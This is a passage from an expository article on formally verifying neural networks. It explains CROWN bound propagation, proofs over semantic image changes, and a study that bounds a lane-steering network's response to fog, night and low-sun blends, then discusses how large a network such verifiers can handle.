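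### How bound propagation works

Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and calculates a range that the output can't leave. The simplest version tracks a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which gives much narrower ranges.

For example, a tiny network might have one input, the fog strength s, which ranges from 0 to 1. It has two ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. The first receives 4s − 1, the second receives 2s, and the steering is the first neuron's output minus the second's. As s increases, the steering falls from 0 to −0.5 at s = 0.25, then rises to 1 at s = 1 because the first neuron's input is positive above s = 0.25.

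Tracking each neuron separately gives an output between 0 and 3 for the first and between 0 and 2 for the second, so the steering must lie between −2 and 3. This range is far too wide, because the calculation allows the first neuron to respond to dense fog while the second responds to clear air.

CROWN tracks how each neuron depends on s. It bounds the first neuron's output between two straight lines, 3s above and 4s − 1 below. Subtracting 2s puts the steering between 2s − 1 and s, and so between −1 and 1. In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output in this way, layer by layer, until it has upper and lower bounds that are linear in the original inputs.

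Splitting the range makes the result more exact. If a tester divides s into four equal parts, the bend falls on a boundary between two parts, so every line fits perfectly and the limits become the true values, −0.5 and 1. Such limits can be too wide but never too narrow, so if they stay within the tolerance, no setting can cause a failure. If they don't, there may be a failure, or the limits may be too wide. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes branch and bound as the standard remedy. This method keeps splitting the inputs, or the cases in which a neuron is on or off, until it has proved every part safe or found a real failure.

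### Earlier proofs over brightness and colour

The earliest proofs about networks mostly allowed every pixel to change independently within a small range. For brightness, this includes an enormous number of irrelevant images in which some pixels get lighter and others darker. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, instead placed an extra layer in front of the network to calculate the alteration. A brightness change b and a contrast change c turn a pixel x into

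min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1),

which two ReLU neurons can calculate exactly. The input is then just b and c, and ordinary bound propagation can handle the extended network.

The table shows the average size of change that was proved harmless for a small network that recognises traffic signs. The last column shows the average size at which a grid search found an error, so the true limit lies between the last two columns. Hue runs from 0 to 6, and the other two from 0 to 1.

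| Alteration | Separate range for each pixel | Extra layer | Extra layer and splitting | Error found by grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With splitting, the proved range extends nearly to the errors that the grid found, leaving little unknown. Rotation was harder because pixels change abruptly as the image turns. For the same network, a single calculation proved rotations harmless only up to 0.04 degrees. Splitting the angle very finely raised this to 31.5 degrees, close to the average of 33.4 degrees at which the grid found errors. The gap stayed wide for small photographs. On one network, the proof covered rotations up to 14.8 degrees, while errors appeared at 37.5 degrees.

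### A bound on every blend of two images

Ghalan and colleagues brought this approach to steering. Having rejected Koschmieder's formula for fog, they rendered each view twice from the same camera position, once clear and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (altered − clear),

where s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). They divided this range into 16 parts, used CROWN to bound the steering change in each, and took the worst. With only four parts, the limit for one of their tests came out 7% above the tolerance. They then averaged the changes over camera positions along the whole route. A network passes if the average stays within 0.84 degrees whatever the strength at each position.

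On both a highway and an arterial road with tighter bends, they tested one network trained only in clear weather and another trained in all four conditions. Each drove three laps per condition at full strength. The table compares the drives with the calculation:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Passed, proved | Failed, not proved | Failed, not proved |
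| Highway, mixed | Passed, proved | Passed, proved | Passed, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Failed, not proved | Failed, not proved | Failed, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed | Passed, not proved | Passed, not proved | Passed, proved |

The two agree in 10 of 12 cases. No network with a proof left its lane, but one of them, the mixed-trained network, strayed 2.19 feet from the lane centre in low sun on the arterial road, which is the entire margin. It had already strayed 1.30 feet in clear weather. The calculation compares the network's steering in low sun with its steering in clear weather, so it does not account for errors present in both.

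### Were the failures between the test cases?

Ghalan and colleagues argue that the clear-trained network's failures on the arterial road lay "between the test cases". In fog, its average steering change was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. In low sun, the figures were 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. Anyone who calculated the change only at full strength would have approved the network, even though it left its lane on every lap.

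The intermediate results don't explain the failed laps, because the car drove those laps at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving at intermediate strengths to future work. On the highway, the clear-trained network also failed in low sun, although no single strength pushed its average outside the tolerance. So in three of the five failed cases, the calculation for the condition driven did not predict the failure, and the verdict "not proved" was correct only because of conditions that the car never met.

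A better explanation may be that lasting errors in opposite directions cancelled in the average, or that the tolerance is too loose for this road. The tolerance is based on errors lasting 1.85 seconds, a time fitted on the highway. If errors lasted about 2.3 seconds on the arterial road, full-strength fog would exceed the tolerance. For low sun to exceed it, errors would have to last just over 3 seconds. By the same reasoning, the 1% excess at s = 0.41 is too small to mean much.

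Blending a clear image with a foggy one also differs from rendering weaker fog. Suppose full-strength fog lets through 67% of the light from an object 20 metres away and 14% from one at 100 metres. By Koschmieder's formula, fog of half the density would let through 82% and 37%. A half-and-half blend with the clear image lets through 83% and 57%, so the near part of the road looks right but the distant part is much too clear. A blend of clear day and night contains half-bright headlight beams on a half-sunlit road. In the brightness proofs of Mohapatra and colleagues, by contrast, every intermediate setting is a real change of brightness. CARLA can render lighter fog and other sun angles directly, so a few extra laps would show whether the failures found on intermediate blends also occur in rendered scenes.

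For the mixed-trained network on the arterial road, the calculated worst case is even less like ordinary driving. No single strength of fog or night moved the network's average outside the tolerance, which fits its clean laps. The proof failed because the strength could differ at each of 133 positions, about 14 metres apart. With the most harmful strength at every position, the average reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These averages come from real network outputs, not loose limits, but no road has fog that thickens and clears every 14 metres in exactly the most harmful pattern. The failed proof may still point to a weakness in fog. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more such networks and drove 83 laps with a stricter requirement. None of the networks passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it.

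They also note that ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ combinations, too many for anyone to drive or sample. A tester can still find the worst combination with only 1,330 runs of the network. The average change is largest when the change at each position is largest, so the tester can treat the positions separately. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten.

### How large a network the proofs can handle

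In 2018, according to Zhang and colleagues, an exact method could need several hours for a network with 300 neurons, while CROWN could bound one with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The largest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues bounded has 101,888 neurons, and computing its bounds took minutes on one graphics card. They used a PilotNet-style network with about 107,000 neurons and more layers to train the smaller networks, but did not try to bound it. Among networks with equal numbers of neurons, deeper ones had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

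In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, including one for VGG-16, an image classifier far larger than DAVE-2. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN with branch and bound. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that the tools solved every problem about it, and the time limits ruled out very long proofs.

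Memory is now a major obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) spreads a network's weights over two graphics cards, which lowered peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for a large ResNet that classifies small photographs. During branch and bound, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes of the lines that replace each neuron, so spreading the weights has limited benefit.

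The number of scene parameters matters as much as the size of the network. Dividing the range of one blend into 16 parts is enough, but dividing the ranges of six parameters the same way would give about 17 million combinations for every camera position. Branch and bound can avoid many of these by splitting only where the bounds are too wide, though its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

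All these proofs also treat each image separately. *Closing the Loop* applies branch and bound to feedback systems, in which a network's output affects its next input. To do the same for a steering network, a verifier would need a formula for how the camera image changes as the car moves, but CARLA provides only the finished images.
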